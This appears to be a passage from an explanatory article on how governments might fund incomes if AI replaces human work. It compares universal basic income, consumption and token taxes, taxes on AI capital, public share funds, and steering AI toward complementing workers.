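The public and the economists differed most on the job guarantee. The public was about four times as likely to support it, although the economists expected it to raise participation the most. The economists may have doubted that the jobs would be worth doing, or that the money would be enough. The proposal relies on a 0.5% value-added tax, a kind of sales tax. Americans consume roughly $21 trillion in goods and services a year, so the tax would raise at most about $105 billion. A full-time job at $15 an hour costs $31,200 a year before benefits, so this would pay for fewer than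 3.4 million jobs.

Respondents gave their opinions without assuming a particular pace of AI progress, so the economists' doubts about basic income are weak evidence of what they would want if most people couldn't find work. They objected mainly that it would discourage work and require a large tax, and the first objection matters much less if employers no longer need the workers. Some respondents thought rapid progress would make basic income inevitable.

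### A basic income in numbers

Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) accepts that retraining and job matching may fail if AI becomes a general substitute for human labour. People would then need another source of income. The simplest proposal is a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work.

The United States has about 342 million people. Paying each of them $15,000 a year, slightly less than the poverty line for someone living alone, would cost about $5.1 trillion. The federal government collected about $5.2 trillion from all taxes in the 2025 fiscal year, so the payments would leave almost none of that revenue for pensions, health care, defence or interest.

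The cheaper version in the survey, $12,000 for each of about 270 million adults, would cost $3.2 trillion. A 15% value-added tax on all consumption would raise about $3.15 trillion, but rich countries with such taxes typically collect less than 60% of what a tax without exemptions or evasion would bring in. At that rate, the tax would fall more than $1.2 trillion short.

These totals exaggerate how much money would change hands. Americans' personal income is about $26 trillion a year, so an extra 20% tax on all of it would pay for the $15,000 version. Someone with an income of $75,000 would pay $15,000 and get $15,000 back. The net transfer, from people above that income to people below it, would be much smaller than $5.1 trillion. But everyone would still keep 20 cents less of each extra dollar earned.

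Governments could also save money by abolishing other benefits, but many poor people would lose out. The average Social Security pension is more than one and a half times the $15,000 basic income payment. Dynan and colleagues cite research finding that a basic income would send a much larger share of its money than existing programmes do to people who are neither old nor disabled and have no children.

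Faster growth would make the payment more affordable. It would cost about 17% of GDP now, but about 8% if the economy doubled and the payment stayed the same. But people living on a fixed payment would fall further behind everyone else, so it matters whether the payment rises with the economy.

### Why taxes on wages run short

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, show that the most a government can raise by taxing labour, as a share of output, approaches zero as capital's share of income approaches 100%. A 30% tax on wages raises 16.5% of GDP when labour's share of income is 55%, but only 1.5% when it is 5%. With a 5% share, even a 100% tax on wages could not raise more than 5% of GDP.

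Growth could hide the problem for some time. In the example from the beginning, the economy grew from 100 to 200 while total pay rose from 60 to 70. Revenue from a 30% tax on pay would rise from 18 to 21, but fall from 18% to 10.5% of GDP. The government could still pay for anything whose price hadn't changed, but it would struggle to pay for benefits meant to rise with average incomes.

ITIF's *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* (2026) relies on this effect. ITIF, a think tank whose funders include technology companies, calculates that if the labour share starts at 57%, it would have to drop to 52% in a single year before tax revenue fell. For the tax base to keep weakening over a decade, the share would have to fall to about 21%, which ITIF considers too extreme to plan for. The economists in the survey expect a labour share of 45% in 2050 even with rapid AI progress, so ITIF is probably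 right about the next ten years. Its calculation is not reassuring if the share eventually approaches zero, as in Restrepo's model.

Governments also tax capital less than labour. In their scenario of permanent job loss, Dynan and colleagues assume that the extra capital income is taxed at an average of 15%, compared with about 26% for the richest fifth's income overall. AI adds twice as much to yearly productivity growth in this scenario as in their milder scenarios with rising inequality, but it lowers federal debt after 30 years by the same amount, 49% of GDP. If the richest fifth received the extra income as both pay and profits, the reduction would be 94% of GDP.

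### What to tax instead

Korinek and Lockwood would first rely more on taxing consumption. An heir who has never worked pays no tax on wages, but she pays a consumption tax whenever she buys something. If the tax rate stays constant, she faces the same rate whether she spends now or later, so the tax doesn't discourage investment. Poor people spend a larger share of their income than rich people do, so the tax takes a larger share of it, but a cash payment to everyone can make up for that. With a 20% tax and a payment of $5,000, someone who buys $20,000 worth of goods gains $1,000, while someone who buys $200,000 worth loses $35,000.

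Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI capital directly only once autonomous AI systems use much of what they produce to build more machines. People would consume little of that output, so a consumption tax would collect little from it. They compare the problem to a harvest, where taking more now gives people more to consume but leaves less to grow. In their simple model, the best yearly tax rate on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, which economists commonly put at around 4%.

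Other proposals would tax AI use right away. AI companies already count tokens, the small pieces of text that their models process, and could pay a tax on each one. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments could audit such a tax using existing ways of tracking computing, though it lists models that firms run on their own computers as an unsolved problem. ITIF objects that a token tax would punish firms for becoming more productive and would hurt small firms most. As a compromise, Korinek and Lockwood suggest taxing tokens only when a consumer buys them, as an ordinary sales tax does with other goods.

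### Taxing AI once office workers envy manual workers

*Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) finds that the right tax on AI depends on whether cognitive or manual workers earn more. In the model, some people are better at cognitive work and others at manual work. AI lowers cognitive wages relative to manual wages, while traditional machines and buildings raise them. The government wants to share income more equally without giving the better-paid group a reason to work less and settle for the worse-paid group's income.

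Suppose cognitive workers earn $40 an hour and manual workers $20. A manual worker makes $800 in a 40-hour week, and the government tops this up. A cognitive worker could earn $800 in 20 hours and collect the same top-up. If AI pushes the cognitive wage down to $30, she would need almost 27 hours, so cutting her hours to qualify is less tempting and the government can offer a larger top-up. At this stage, the best policy in the model is to subsidize AI.

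Then AI pushes the cognitive wage down to $15. Manual workers now earn more per hour, and can make the same $600 as a cognitive worker in only 30 hours. More AI would widen the wage gap, so they could match a cognitive worker's income in even fewer hours. The government should therefore tax AI and subsidise both manual work and traditional capital. Adding a basic income doesn't change these results.

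The paper describes the turning point as the moment when cognitive workers start to consider manual jobs, but nobody in the model can switch between the two kinds of work. If office workers could retrain as roofers, they would push down roofers' pay and might delay the reversal. The model also gives the direction of the tax but not its size, and it leaves out the slow and painful moves between jobs that justify Lehr and Restrepo's temporary tax. Cognitive work still generally pays better than manual work, so on this argument alone it is too early to tax AI.

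### Owning a share of the machines

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, September 2026) compares ways to share income once AI can do all essential work. In its model, production needs both physical capital, including compute and robots, and cognitive work by people or AI. Software is easy to copy, so it eventually becomes abundant. Hardware then limits growth, and its owners' share of income rises toward 100%.

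This makes a token tax one of the weakest options in the long run. It might reduce inequality at first, but AI software would earn a shrinking share of income, so the tax would raise less and less. That conclusion depends on the software becoming cheap. If a few companies controlled the best models and kept prices high, a tax on them could raise money for much longer.

Growiec and colleagues favour either a basic income that is funded by taxes on capital and rises with capital income, or universal basic capital, which gives everyone a share in the capital itself. Suppose machines earn 100 a year for one owner in an economy of ten people. A 30% tax shared equally gives each person 3, and so does splitting 30% of the shares equally among them. But the owner can lobby for a lower tax or move profits abroad, while shares that people already hold are harder to take back. The shares also pay more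 as the machines earn more. Growiec and colleagues add that people must not be able to sell their shares, or ownership would become concentrated again.

The government could also hold the shares in a public fund. Alaska has done this with oil money for decades, and its fund paid each eligible resident $1,000 in 2025. A national fund would have to be enormous to replace wages. With a 4% annual return, it would need about $128 trillion to pay every American $15,000 a year. All US-listed shares together were worth roughly $70 trillion at the end of 2025. A fund that owned a tenth of those shares could pay each person about $820 a year at the same return.

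If AI made the companies ten times as valuable, the same tenth would pay about $8,200. Korinek and Lockwood therefore see public funds and widely held shares as insurance, which pays little if AI falls short of expectations and a lot if it replaces human work. A government has to buy this insurance before share prices reflect the gains. If it borrows the money, it is betting on the stock market with taxpayers' money, and politicians may be tempted to run the companies it invests in.

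### Incentives, capital flight and timing

Higher taxes on capital discourage saving and investment, and in Restrepo's model growth comes from accumulating compute. Taxing land avoids this problem because nobody can produce less land in response. But natural resources earn less than 5% of income, according to research that Growiec and colleagues cite, so even a very high tax on them could not replace taxes on wages.

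Capital can also leave the country. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) considers countries that, like the United Kingdom, buy most of their AI from abroad. About a third of what an employer spends on a worker goes to the government in tax. Suppose a British firm spends £60,000 on an employee, of which £20,000 is tax, and replaces her with an American AI service. If the service costs £10,000, the firm's profit rises by £50,000 and British corporation tax at 25% brings in £12,500. If the supplier can charge £55,000, the firm's profit rises by only £5,000 and the tax brings in £1,250, because the rest of the gain goes to the American supplier.

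A consumption tax is harder to avoid, since buyers pay it where they live. Growiec and colleagues also mention a proposal to base companies' contributions to a public capital fund on their sales in the country. This rule would cover the American supplier, but the US government might retaliate.

Taxing AI companies' profits may bring in too little when workers first need help. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models an economy in which AI replaces some workers, others build it, and a third group benefits from using it. When a single company sells the AI, its profits at first grow more slowly than the losses of the workers it displaces. The government therefore also has to tax the people who build AI, whose wages are rising fast, until the profits are large enough on their own.

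How the tax on AI's builders changes over time also depends on its goal. If the goal is to keep displaced workers at their old standard of living, the tax rises and later falls, because a growing economy makes the same help easier to afford. If the goal is to give everyone an equal share of the gains, the tax has to keep rising. Jackson and Kanik assume that these taxes don't make anyone work less, so the actual cost would be higher.

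### Bargaining power and political voice

Brynjolfsson worries that whoever controls the machines could stop paying everyone else. People who lost their economic power would also lose political power, so they couldn't change the arrangement that made them powerless. He calls this the Turing Trap, and he thinks both researchers and managers are tempted into it. Researchers like to copy human abilities because they know those abilities are possible, and managers find it easier to replace a worker with a machine than to redesign the business.

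People can keep political influence without working. Most American pensioners don't have jobs, yet politicians hesitate to cut Social Security. But pensioners can say that they paid for their benefits during their working lives, and today's workers defend the programme because they expect to need it. Someone who has never had a job could rely on neither reason. She could still vote, so the risk of losing political influence along with work is greatest where owners of AI can also buy influence over elections, or where a government no longer needs its citizens' taxes or labour.

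Dynan and colleagues note that a narrow majority in Congress can lower a tax, while taking away people's shares would face greater legal and political obstacles. This is an argument for giving people shares rather than cash payments. Shares would not protect people from a government that ignored property rights, but none of the other options on the list would either.

### Being needed

People could also lose the recognition that comes from doing something others depend on, as Restrepo's title, *We Won't be Missed*, suggests. In the food and energy example, if half of the workers stayed at home, output would fall by a quarter with 1,000 units of compute, but by only about 0.5% with 100,000 units. People would earn the same wage in both cases, but far less of the economy's output would depend on their work in the second.

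Dynan and colleagues report a survey that asked 12,000 Americans to imagine robots doing almost every job better and more cheaply. About 67% thought this would be mostly bad because people need jobs for purpose and dignity, and 21% thought it would be mostly good. When asked how people should get an income in that case, 39% chose guaranteed public jobs and 31% chose a universal payment. In an experiment in a refugee camp, work improved people's wellbeing more than cash alone did, and two-thirds of those employed were willing to keep working for a while without pay.

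One reply is that few people are indispensable even now. An accountant can usually be replaced within months if she resigns, but she may still find her job meaningful because her colleagues and clients appreciate her. Her family and friends would miss her even if her absence had no effect on GDP.

A German study that Dynan and colleagues cite found that long-term unemployed people became much more satisfied with their lives when they retired, even though they still had no work. People who retired from a job were about as satisfied as they had been while working. The unemployed apparently suffered partly because others expected them to have a job. That expectation might weaken if hardly anyone had a job, but nobody knows how long this would take. The refugees may also have valued work so highly because a camp offers little else to do.

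If people need work, public jobs might be better than cash. Dynan and colleagues suggest jobs caring for children and old people, because this work needs little equipment and, in some cases, little training, and many families can't afford enough of it. But if people know what is good for them, the government could give them money and let them volunteer. Korinek and Lockwood cite a model in which tying payments to work makes sense only if work has benefits that people don't take into account, such as the company they provide for their colleagues.

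### Can anyone steer AI toward helping workers?

The July statement called for institutions that steer AI toward complementing people. This would prevent much of the damage instead of repairing it afterward. Brynjolfsson argues this approach would also create more wealth. If the ancient Greeks had automated all their work, they would have had endless free clay pots and carts but no modern medicine. Most of the gains since then have come from new products, and about 60% of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

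A government could begin with the tax system. Acemoglu and co-authors have found that American tax law favours investment in machines over employment, and Dynan and colleagues estimate that abolishing payroll taxes would make workers roughly 15% cheaper. That could lead employers to choose a person where a machine is only slightly cheaper. It would make no difference where the gap is large, as with tax advice that costs $25 from AI and $1,000 from a person. Abolishing payroll taxes would also remove the contributions that make Social Security feel like something people have earned.

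In *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age*, Sperling insists that people can still decide where technology leads. They have more control over particular products than over the underlying models. A company can build a tool that helps an analyst check a report, and a public hospital can choose to buy one. But the model inside the tool can usually write the report as well.

The distinction between AI that complements workers and AI that replaces them may also disappear as the model improves. AI that did the tax advisers' desk work nearly doubled the value of their time, but only until it could also talk to clients. To keep AI a complement, a government would have to prevent it from learning the last task or prevent firms from using it for that task, even while competitors abroad did neither.
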